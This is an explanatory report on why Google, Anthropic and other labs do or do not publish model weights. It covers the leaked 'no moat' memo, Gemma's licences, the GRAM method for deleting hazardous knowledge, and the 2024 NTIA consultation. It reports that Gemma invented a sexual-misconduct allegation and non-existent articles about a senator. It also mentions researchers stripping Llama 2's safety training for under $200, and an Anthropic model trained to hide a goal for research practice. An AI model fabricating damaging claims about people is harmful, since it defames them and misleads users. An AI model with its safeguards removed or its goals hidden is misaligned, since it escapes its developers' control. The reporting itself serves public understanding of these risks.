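In early April 2023, an engineer whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau circulated a document inside Google arguing that this kind of secrecy was futile. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked text in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), warning that it was one employee's opinion and that the firm disagreed with it.

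Sernau was impressed by what outsiders had done with Meta's LLaMA in the weeks since it leaked. Many of them used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers. LoRA keeps each grid fixed, trains two much thinner ones, and adds their product to the original. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, using thin grids of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sernau wrote that hobbyists were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

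He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and own the platform others built on, as it had with Chrome and Android. "We cannot hope to both drive innovation and control it," he wrote.

His evidence that open models had nearly caught up was weak. One comparison he cited used GPT-4 as the judge, a method he called suspect. In another, people either preferred the open model Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, which could happen even if ChatGPT were better.

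That July, Hassabis told The Verge he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail, according to a copy of the interview on TechYes. Google did roughly what Sernau had recommended when it launched Gemma ten months after the memo circulated, but that doesn't show that he persuaded anyone. Google also kept building the giant models that he thought were slowing it down.

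### The Gemma models

Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes the family as lightweight models built from the same technology as Gemini. The main releases so far are these:

| Version | Launch | Sizes, in billions of weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | February 2024 | 2 and 7 | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 9 and 27, with a 2 added in July | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 | Google's own terms |
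| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | About 2, 4, 26 and 31, with a 12 added in June | Apache 2.0 |

The sizes given for the two smallest Gemma 4 models are "effective" sizes, which count only the weights the model uses at once. The 26-billion-weight model is a mixture of experts, like gpt-oss, and uses 3.8 billion weights for each token. The largest model uses all its weights for every token. Its weights take up about 62 gigabytes at sixteen bits each, so it fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip without compression. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented the model added in June as one for laptops.

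Google's original terms for Gemma allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses, and anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same bans. Google also reserved the right to restrict a user's access, remotely if necessary, if it believed the user had broken the terms. It could restrict access on its own servers, but it had no obvious way to block the use of a copy on someone else's computer.

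Google dropped these terms with Gemma 4, released on 2 April 2026. Van Weelie (2026), in *Google releases Gemma 4*, called the new licence a significant shift, and Techzine's *Google launches Gemma 4 with a broad licensing model* noted that it removed the earlier restrictions. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, credits feedback from developers for the change. Developers also had alternatives by then. OpenAI had released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 eight months earlier, so a company whose lawyers disliked Google's terms could use another model.

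Gemma 4 was still the current generation at the end of 2026. In December, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) described a model based on Gemma 4 that predicts how cells react to drugs.

### How far behind Gemini is it?

When Google announced Gemma 4, it said the largest model ranked third among open models on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The announcement didn't include a comparison with Gemini, but Google has published scores for both families on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Random guessing would score about 25%.

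| Date | Best Gemma | Score | Best Gemini | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4% | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64.7% |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 84.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% |

The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 10, but this slightly overstates Gemma's progress, because there is less room for a gap as scores approach 100%. Gemma got about 1.6 times as many questions wrong as Gemini in March 2025, and almost three times as many in April 2026. Much of Gemma's improvement probably comes from Gemma 4's ability to reason at length before it answers, which Gemma 3 was not designed to do.

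The time lag is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released two weeks after Gemma 3, scored 84.0%, so on this test the best Gemma of April 2026 was about level with the best Gemini of a year earlier. This is only one test, and a small model that does well on science questions may still be much worse at long programming tasks or at recalling obscure facts.

### Hassabis on bad actors and one-way doors

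Hassabis also suggested, on DeepMind's podcast in 2024, that laboratories might publish only models about a year behind the frontier, and he regarded Gemma as roughly an example of this. He said openness was almost always good, but made an exception for technology with both helpful and dangerous uses. If people misuse a closed model, he said, its developer can cut them off, but publishing the weights is "a one-way door".

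Releasing Gemma but not Gemini gives defenders time to prepare, as does Meta's practice of publishing a model less capable than its best. It also lets Google see how people try to misuse Gemini before it decides whether to release the weights of a similar model.

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast earlier that year, Hassabis asked how people who favour publishing everything would stop criminals or rogue states from using an open general-purpose model for harm. He did not know the answer himself, but he had not heard a convincing one from them either. He was still asking a year later, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), and he was more worried about agents, which can do more damage in the wrong hands because they can act on a user's behalf.

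Zuckerberg's answer, that defenders with good AI would keep attackers in check, covers only some of the dangers that worry Hassabis. Hassabis's question also applies to Gemma, because keeping it behind Gemini delays the risk but doesn't settle what is safe to release. If a Gemini model becomes capable enough to help someone make a weapon, a Gemma model a year behind will reach the same level a year later, unless Google stops releasing Gemma models or finds a way to leave the dangerous knowledge out.

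Hassabis seems to accept this. In 2024 he thought openness was fine for the moment but would become dangerous in two to four years. In July 2026 he warned that within 18 months, the hacking abilities of the best models, along with worse biological and nuclear threats, could be in open models that were, in the words of Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), "beyond any government's control." He added that closed models would be dangerous too. His 2024 and 2026 forecasts agree quite well, since both allow for serious danger by early 2028.

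Hassabis's remedy, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, was an American standards body, paid for mostly by the industry, that would have up to 30 days before release to test what the most capable models can do. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Later, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

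The exemption would suit Google, because Gemma would probably qualify for it, while a large open model from Meta or a Chinese company might not. But Gemini would also have to be tested, so the plan would not burden only Google's rivals. Later that month Hassabis wrote that "a strong and secure open ecosystem is important", according to Benzinga's *Demis Hassabis Backs Jensen Huang's AI Vision* (2026), and Google belatedly signed the industry's letter supporting open weights. He again wanted standards for both open and closed models.

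None of this explains why Google has not published an old Gemini. By the end of 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was well over a year behind the frontier, and anyone could download a Gemma model with about the same score on science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have other abilities that Google considers risky, but Google has not said so publicly. Publishing it would reveal the size and design of a model that Google built to sell, and would let other companies compete with Google to host it.

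Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Google's release of CellGemma four months later fits the policy from before the change.

### What Google gains from Gemma

Google supports openness partly because open technology benefits the company, according to *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog. The post says that users and the wider world benefit too, and cites Android and Kubernetes, a program for running software across many computers, as earlier examples.

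Google publishes the core of Android but keeps its app store and its own apps proprietary. It gave Kubernetes away and charges customers to run it for them. In both cases, the free software leads people to something Google sells or controls, and Google hopes Gemma will do the same. When it launched Gemma, Google said the models "complement our Gemini models".

Gemma and Gemini are most closely connected on phones. Google worked with its Pixel phone team and the chipmakers Qualcomm and MediaTek on the two smallest Gemma 4 models, which run offline. Android developers can use them to build early versions of apps that will later work with Gemini Nano 4, the small Gemini model that Google supplies for phones. A developer who starts with free Gemma weights therefore ends up making Android apps for Gemini Nano. Google also puts Gemini Nano in Chrome, so web developers can use a model that runs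 on the visitor's own computer.

Small models are also harder to keep secret. A model that runs on a phone has to be stored on the phone, where a skilled owner may be able to extract it. A company that wants its AI on billions of devices therefore loses less by publishing models of that size than by publishing one that runs only in its data centres.

Google can also earn money from Gemma through its cloud business. The launch announcement recommends running models locally for offline work, then lists half a dozen ways to run Gemma on Google Cloud, including on chips that Google designs. One of these options is for governments and companies that must keep data within a particular country. Customers who get the weights for free may still pay Google for computing, but they may just as easily rent computers from Amazon, because the Apache 2.0 license lets any cloud company host the model.

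Google and Meta both make most of their money from advertising, so Google could also have afforded to give its models away when Meta did. But Google had a large cloud business in 2023, with customers who would pay for Gemini, and Meta had none. Publishing Gemini would therefore have lost Google revenue that Meta did not stand to lose by publishing Llama. Gemini is also a product itself, with more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal.

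Albergotti (2026) argued in *Google doesn't need the LLM crown* that Google could prosper without the best model, even though its own models were six months behind in coding. If he is right, Google could also release more of its weights without much harm to its business. So far it has chosen to improve Gemma and keep Gemini closed.

The easiest benefit to count is developers' attention. By April 2026, developers had downloaded Gemma more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, including a Bulgarian language model. In *Inside the Gemmaverse*, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced the billionth download on 20 August. Download counts don't show how many people used Gemma or how many developers went on to buy anything from Google.

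### The withdrawal from AI Studio

In 2025, Google found that it could do little about a Gemma model that embarrassed it. At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had made false claims about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about false claims concerning herself. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma invented an allegation of sexual misconduct during a state senate campaign, gave the wrong year for the campaign, and linked to news articles that did not exist.

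Senator Marsha Blackburn gave Google a week to explain how this had happened and how it would remove the material. Within days Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, a website where people can try its models without downloading them (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, 2025). Google told her that all language models sometimes make things up, and it distinguished consumer products from models meant for developers.

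The removal did not satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn. In a second letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), she pointed out that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, which were unaffected by Gemma's removal from AI Studio. The removal stopped visitors from putting the question to Gemma on Google's website, which was probably how most people without technical skills would have come across the model. But everyone who had a copy could go on using it, and Google could not correct those copies or even find them all.

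Her other argument is weaker. When she asked Gemini the same question, it did not invent anything, and she took this as proof that Google had left out safeguards it knew how to build. But small models can store fewer facts and tend to make more up, as OpenAI also found with gpt-oss, so the difference may not have been due to safeguards. Google could have filtered Gemma's answers on its AI Studio website, but the filter would not have applied to downloaded copies.

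"Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them," she told Pichai. Google could have shut down Gemini, much as Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 the following June, but it could not have shut down Gemma, because a developer cannot take back weights it has released. Hassabis had been describing the danger of misuse by criminals and hostile states, whereas here an ordinary question was enough to cause harm. A small model can generate false claims about people even if it is too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

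Gemma returned to AI Studio with Gemma 4 about five months later.

### Why Google gets less attention

In its February 2025 interview with Hassabis, Axios observed that the public associated open-source AI with Meta and China. Hassabis replied that Google was a "huge proponent" of it, and mentioned that the company had published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. Google has probably given the field more than Meta has, if research counts as well as weights.

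Google's policy has probably been neglected partly because Google never promised much. People ask why OpenAI isn't open because of its name, and Zuckerberg wrote an essay calling open source the way forward, so journalists had a story when either company changed its policy. Google's biggest change was to withhold LaMDA and PaLM, before ChatGPT had made most people care about language models. Since 2024 its policy has been easy to describe and has barely changed. Musk's lawsuit also made years of OpenAI's private emails public, whereas the best-known private document about Google's policy is a memo by an engineer who disagreed with it.

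Google has released new open models more regularly than OpenAI, but its largest is now smaller than OpenAI's or Meta's. The largest Gemma has 31 billion weights, compared with 117 billion for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 816 billion for Meta's Muse Spark Open. Size matters because people who fear open weights worry most about the largest models, and people who want them for demanding work usually want something bigger than Google offers.

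## Why does Anthropic keep Claude's weights closed?

As of early December 2026, Anthropic has never published the weights of any Claude model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer who publishes a powerful model can no longer stop people from misusing it. That is a reason to keep the newest Claude closed, but it does not explain why Anthropic also withholds the weights of older versions that are weaker than models anyone can download. Critics suspect the company of protecting its business.

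### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic is fairly open with its safety research, which Amodei regards as a public good, according to Fortune (2025). It has released Petri and Bloom, two open-source programs for testing how models behave. It has also published a replica of a model it had trained to hide a goal, so that other researchers could practise uncovering the goal. Its other releases include a dataset of people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

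None of these lets anyone run Claude, and Anthropic gives up little revenue by sharing them. The protocol probably helps sales, since every program that supports it can work with Claude.

In its 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety", Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. The essay was about research, but the same reasoning applies to weights, since releasing them would have let other developers learn from Claude's design and build on it.

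### The Senate hearing in 2023

Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) focuses on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps in making them that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could supply some of these steps, but unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of them within two to three years. He warned that criminals might then build their own AI, steal one, or adapt an open-source model if one was powerful enough.

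Near the end of the hearing, Senator Blumenthal asked about open models and mentioned Llama. According to a transcript from Tech Policy Press, Amodei said the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and that the benefits of small and medium-sized ones might outweigh their drawbacks. He worried that larger ones were "going down a very dangerous path". He said a developer that controls a model can alter it or cut off a user, but once it releases the weights, the model is "entirely out of your hands". He acknowledged that someone might find a way to publish models with guardrails that were hard to remove, and he wanted the senators to challenge advocates of open models to solve that problem.

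He had given another reason earlier in the hearing, when he was not discussing open models. He wanted developers to test models before release, but he expected that at least one model would pass the tests and then turn out to be dangerous, so the government would also need a way to have models recalled or modified. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a strong argument for keeping powerful models closed even if their developer has done every test carefully.

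Amodei may have expected the danger too soon. In July 2026, at the end of the three-year period he had predicted, he was still writing about what "sufficiently capable models may be able to" do with viruses.

Anthropic was more tentative the following year. *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) said that the vast majority of existing AI systems, and perhaps all of them, were safe to publish. It also warned that full openness might become hard to reconcile with safety at the frontier if models became able to cause catastrophes, but stressed that whether they would was unresolved.

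### The "red herring" interview

In July 2025 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Amodei whether customers might replace Claude with an open model once one was good enough. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei replied that openness works differently in AI than in other software because nobody can read a model's weights like source code, which makes it harder for many people to improve the model together. He called open source "a red herring" and said that when DeepSeek released a model, he cared only whether it was better than Anthropic's at the things that mattered. He added that open models are not free, because someone has to pay to run them.

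This does not contradict his testimony. In 2023 he was talking about criminals, and in 2025 about competitors.

It is only partly convincing as a claim about competition, though. People who got hold of Meta's first LLaMA did build on one another's work, which alarmed Luke Sernau at Google. Running an open model costs money, but hosting companies compete on price. Releasing Claude's weights would also matter a great deal to Anthropic, because rivals could then sell access to Claude.

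### The position paper of July 2026

In July 2026, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models after the success of one called Kimi K3. Much of the industry signed a letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not. On 27 July, Anthropic published a position paper in which Amodei denied ever seeking a ban and described two dangers that worried him more than competition from open models.

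His main worry was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Anthropic's paper treats open weights as irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

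His second worry was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models would have "serious alignment problems", meaning that they might pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights could make these risks worse, for much the same reasons he had given the Senate. But he did not think banning American businesses from using open-weight models would help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

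Amodei proposed three measures instead. First, the United States should refuse to sell powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He argued that China makes too few chips to overtake American AI without American ones.

Second, the government should act against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). Anthropic bans such accounts, but it acknowledged in a footnote described by PPC Land that it often identifies them only after they have copied a good deal.

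Third, developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before releasing them. Amodei thought the tests would have to be global to work. He hoped China might agree, because it too has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

Of the three, only testing would do much to restrict what Meta or OpenAI could publish. Amodei did not say in the paper what should happen to a model that failed. In an essay the month before, he had argued that the release of a frontier model should be "blocked or reversed" if it did not meet high safety standards. A release of open weights can only be blocked, because it cannot be reversed once the weights are public. So Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category, but he would support blocking the release of one that failed its tests.

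### Two disagreements with the industry letter

Amodei agreed with much of the industry's letter, including its claims that open weights widen access to AI and give customers more control. He disputed its claims about safeguards and defence.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter, argued that publishing weights lets a broad community find a model's weaknesses and develop protections. Amodei thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Research gives some support to both views. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2's largest chat model with less than $200 of computing. They could demonstrate this weakness because Meta had published the weights, which fits the letter's argument, although finding a weakness is easier than fixing it.

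The letter argued that cybersecurity teams need models as capable as those attackers use. In response, Amodei wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. He gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines.

The letter and Amodei could both be right, because the letter's example was hacking and his was disease. Zuckerberg's 2024 case for open models had the same gap. Amodei also made the letter sound more certain than it was. He disputed that open models "necessarily" make safeguards easier, but the signatories wrote only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety.

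Even in computer security, the case for closed weights depends on who is attacking. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that closed weights hinder less capable attackers but do little against anyone who can train a model or steal one. It thought the case for restrictions would be much stronger once models were consistently better at hacking than human experts.

### Has Amodei been consistent?

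Amodei wrote in the paper that he had held his views on both dangers "consistently for many years". His 2023 testimony allows a comparison.

| Subject | July 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger he stressed most | Misuse, especially of biology | Authoritarian governments with the most powerful AI |
| Less capable open models | Benefits may outweigh the costs | A public good, if they lack dangerous capabilities |
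| Powerful open models | "A very dangerous path" | Potentially riskier than closed ones, but tests should decide |
| Mandatory testing | For "all models" | For sufficiently capable models |
| Chips | Secure the supply chain | Sell no powerful chips to China |
| Distillation | Not mentioned | Act against it |

The testimony supports his central claim, because he did not ask the Senate to ban open models. He also recommended testing and chip supply controls three years before the paper.

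Amodei has evidently worried about misuse by both small groups and governments for some time, but he has not always put governments first. In 2023 he told the senators that he most wanted their attention on the risks of the next two to three years. He spent pages of his written statement on biological misuse and other attacks, and one sentence on the balance of power between nations. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay he cites in the paper, Amodei (2026) discussed misuse by small groups and by governments as separate risks. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work".

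Chinese developers' progress may explain the change of emphasis. At the 2023 hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that they had mostly built inferior copies of American systems. By 2026 their models were close behind American ones. But the new emphasis also suited Anthropic, because it let Amodei call open weights irrelevant to his greatest fear just as other companies were accusing him of wanting to ban them.

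His proposal for testing also became narrower. In 2023 he suggested the law could require tests for "all models", although he may have meant only new and powerful ones. By March 2024 Anthropic wanted tests for only a small number of the largest systems, and wanted to avoid burdening small companies.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules to their own advantage, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The following March Sacks complained that Anthropic wanted developers to get permission from Washington before releasing models. He conceded that its motives might be ideological rather than commercial (MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

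By July 2026 his accusation was about open models in particular, and he wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Other critics made similar complaints, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed laboratories stood to benefit if the government scrutinised open models more closely.

Amodei conceded in the position paper that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He also argued that a ban would not stop criminals, which is a good answer to the accusation that he wanted one. The evidence for that accusation is weak. PPC Land describes a report in which an unnamed source said that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban to the administration every few months, but it does not identify Anthropic as one of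 them.

The answer does not address Sacks's earlier complaint about permission, since mandatory testing could also keep competitors out. Amodei responded to that complaint in August, writing on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller ones, for example by exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets. According to 404 Media, he had previously pointed out that Anthropic backed SB 53, California's AI safety law, only after legislators exempted all but the biggest laboratories.

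Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sided with Amodei and noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

Exemptions for small companies would not help Meta, or a Chinese laboratory that publishes a model nearly as good as Claude. These open-weight developers are the most likely to take Anthropic's customers, and they would find the same test harder to pass. Anthropic explained in 2024 that if tests showed a closed model could help with a serious crime, its developer could add filters or check customers' identities. A developer who wanted to publish the weights would have to train the model to refuse and make the refusals survive fine-tuning. The extra burden reflects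 a real difference in risk, but it would still favour companies like Anthropic.

The company admitted in the same post that it was "not an impartial actor" and lacked the legitimacy to decide what others could publish. It wanted independent bodies to define a narrow set of serious misuses and test for them. That is a sensible response to the conflict of interest, provided the bodies are independent of the companies whose models they test.

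In 2019, Amodei helped write OpenAI's announcement that it was withholding GPT-2. This was two years before Anthropic existed and before OpenAI sold access to any language model, which also counts against the theory that he invented the danger to protect Claude.

But Amodei's safety argument is weak for old models. Claude 2 came out in July 2023, and people can now download far more capable models from other companies. By his standard, an open-weight Claude 2 would be a public good unless it had some dangerous ability that later open models lack. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, so it could still publish them, and it does not appear to have given a safety reason for keeping them closed. A wish to hide the design from rivals is a more plausible reason than the danger of misuse, as it is for Google's old Gemini models.

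### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

In the position paper, Amodei mentioned research that might make open-weight models safer. The software company AE Studio did most of this research, working with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which stores knowledge of sensitive subjects in parts of a model that its developer can delete.

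GRAM adds a small module to each of the model's layers for every sensitive subject, such as virology. The main part of the layer, called the core, is always on, and each module has a switch, *m*, which is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off:

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help predict the next token. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. During training on general text, a random module is sometimes on, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Afterwards, the developer can delete any combination of modules, so one training run with four modules yields 16 possible versions of the model.

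The main experiment used 800-million-weight models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. GRAM did better than filtering when half the data had no subject labels. In that case, the GRAM model performed on deleted subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed like one 85% of the way through. Neither figure is close to zero, partly because general skill with language helps a model predict text on any subject.

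For open weights, the most important question is whether an attacker can restore the deleted knowledge. When Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens of text on the deleted subjects, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. But someone who has downloaded a model can train it on much more text, and the researchers expect that a determined attacker could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

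GRAM, a method for separating dual-use knowledge within a model so that it can be deleted, was tested on models with no more than 5 billion weights, whereas Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate. A model that is good at finding faults in software will be useful to both programmers and hackers, and a developer could hardly delete one use and keep the other. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

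*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar method for models that have already been through their main training. The developer would add extra experts to a mixture-of-experts model, move the hazardous knowledge into them and remove them before publishing the weights. If either method worked on a model the size of Claude, Anthropic could publish a version with little knowledge of how to make biological weapons. The safety case for keeping that version closed would be weaker, but publishing it would still mean giving away something Anthropic could sell.

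## How did US policy and Chinese models affect the positions?

All four companies have faced the same outside pressure three times. The US government consulted the public about open weights in 2024. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the White House endorsed open models. In July 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K3, prompted talk of a ban. Chinese competition probably helped persuade OpenAI to publish a language model again, but otherwise the companies mostly defended positions they already held. The government let them decide whether to publish weights.

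### The 2024 consultation

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, was responsible for the report. It asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332.

OpenAI, Google and Meta replied that March. Anthropic does not appear to have done so, though it gave a view on open weights that month in a post on third-party testing, which discussed when they might become dangerous. The Open Source Initiative's list of notable replies, *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, omits Anthropic, but this is weak evidence because it also omits OpenAI, which did reply. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) was a reply to an earlier NTIA consultation on a different subject.

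The other three answered many of the same questions:

| Question | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are open weights riskier? | Yes, but it mattered little for the models of the day | Yes, in six ways | Not on balance |
| Should some models stay closed? | Perhaps, if they pose severe risks | Yes, some future ones | Yes, for safety or business reasons |
| How should a developer decide? | Test the model, including after hostile fine-tuning | Offer the best models through an API first | Case by case, sometimes starting with researchers |
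| What should the government do? | Improve the science of testing | Help set standards and fund research on open models | Help set standards and avoid restricting open models |

Google gave the fullest account of the dangers, although it had launched Gemma only a month earlier. Its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) listed six ways in which open weights raise the risk. Some were familiar, such as that a developer can't recall a model after releasing it. A less obvious one was that a developer might wrongly believe a model adds little risk and release it before anyone has noticed some of its abilities. Another was that several harmless releases could together create a danger that no single developer had considered, for example if people linked the models.

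Meta (2024) accepted some of the same facts but reached the opposite conclusion. It conceded that developers cannot patch an open model like ordinary software. But it argued that criminals who find a weakness in a closed model are unlikely to report it, whereas a large community can look for weaknesses in an open one. Since releasing Llama 2, Meta had tracked dozens of bug reports and suggestions from developers and used them to improve its next models.

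Meta also wanted the government to look at marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they can already do with closed models and older technology. Its example was phishing, where criminals wrote convincing emails long before language models existed and the harm occurs only when someone falls for one. This is a sensible way to judge a model like Llama 2, but it doesn't always favour open models. If an open model could do something dangerous that no other available tool could, its marginal risk would be high.

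OpenAI had the best example of what a developer gains by keeping control of its models. It had worked with Microsoft to find hackers backed by foreign governments who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and to disrupt their operations. OpenAI would not have seen the hackers if they had been running the models on their own machines. Yet the company also wrote that losing such safeguards had "limited consequences" at the time, because even its most capable models were not especially risky. By its own account, then, catastrophic risk was not yet a reason to keep GPT-4 closed, though more ordinary misuse could have been.

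### What the replies anticipated

The replies are useful partly because they predate the companies' later decisions. Google foresaw a class of models with a "strong presumption against making their weights openly available". It suggested that developers might have to run their most capable models behind an API for an extended period, without a major safety incident, before publishing the weights. Hassabis described a similar delay between Gemini and Gemma later in 2024. But Google's proposal would eventually let a developer publish the weights of the original model, which Google has not done with Gemini.

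OpenAI recommended testing what a hostile person could do to an open model by fine-tuning it, and did so the following year before releasing gpt-oss. It also expected the abilities of the best models to spread eventually, whatever any one company did. Developers could use the time until then to warn the operators of power grids and other vital systems, and to give them early access to the same models for defence.

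Meta was the most candid about money. It wrote in its reply that publishing a model "might not make business sense" at first, "or even at all", given the cost of training, and it cited an estimate that the next generation of models would cost more than $1 billion each. Four months later, Zuckerberg published his essay in praise of open source. The doubts in the reply make Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in 2026 less surprising.

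Each company also recommended arrangements that suited it. Google wanted legal responsibility for an open model to fall mainly on whoever was closest to its final use, which would usually not be Google. OpenAI, which was already assessing its models for catastrophic risks, proposed that developers do so for models costing hundreds of millions of dollars and that cheaper models be exempt. Meta was preparing to publish Llama 3.1 405B when it asked the government to minimise restrictions. These interests do not make the companies' arguments wrong. Google's proposal, for instance, is reasonable if the last company in the chain adds the dangerous feature, but less so if the fault was already in the weights.

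### The NTIA's conclusion

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It adopted the marginal-risk approach that Meta and many others had recommended.

The agency proposed that the government collect evidence about the most capable models, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It also wanted officials to track how long open models took to match closed ones, to get some warning of what people would soon be able to download.

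As the NTIA acknowledged, the plan has a weakness because evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. The government would still have time to act if the model was closed, but if it was already open, a restriction could only stop later releases.

The report covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that posed a serious risk or could easily be modified to pose one. Meta's largest Llama models and Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 2, released the month before, could have qualified by size. The NTIA recommended no immediate restriction, so all four companies could continue as before.

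### DeepSeek R1 and the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and published its weights under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. R1 also cast doubt on the idea that the best free models would always be American.

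OpenAI's position changed the most. Within two weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history over open source, and by the end of March he had announced plans for an open-weight model. He later said that one factor in the decision was the prospect of a world built on Chinese open models. The timing and Altman's own account are reasonably good evidence that Chinese competition influenced OpenAI. But customers were also using Llama and other open models, so OpenAI might have released an open model even without R1.

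In March 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that America needed a balance of open and closed models. The company had made the same argument a year earlier in its comment to the NTIA, which said that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both". That comment referred to "countries of concern" but did not name China. After R1, OpenAI added competition with the Chinese Communist Party to its argument and, more importantly, released an open-weight model of its own.

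Meta was already making the geopolitical argument before R1. It told the NTIA that if the United States restricted its own open models, other countries would fill the gap with models that might not reflect American values. It hoped American technology would become the standard that developers everywhere built on. R1 gave Meta a concrete rival to point to, but Meta soon became more cautious about which models to publish.

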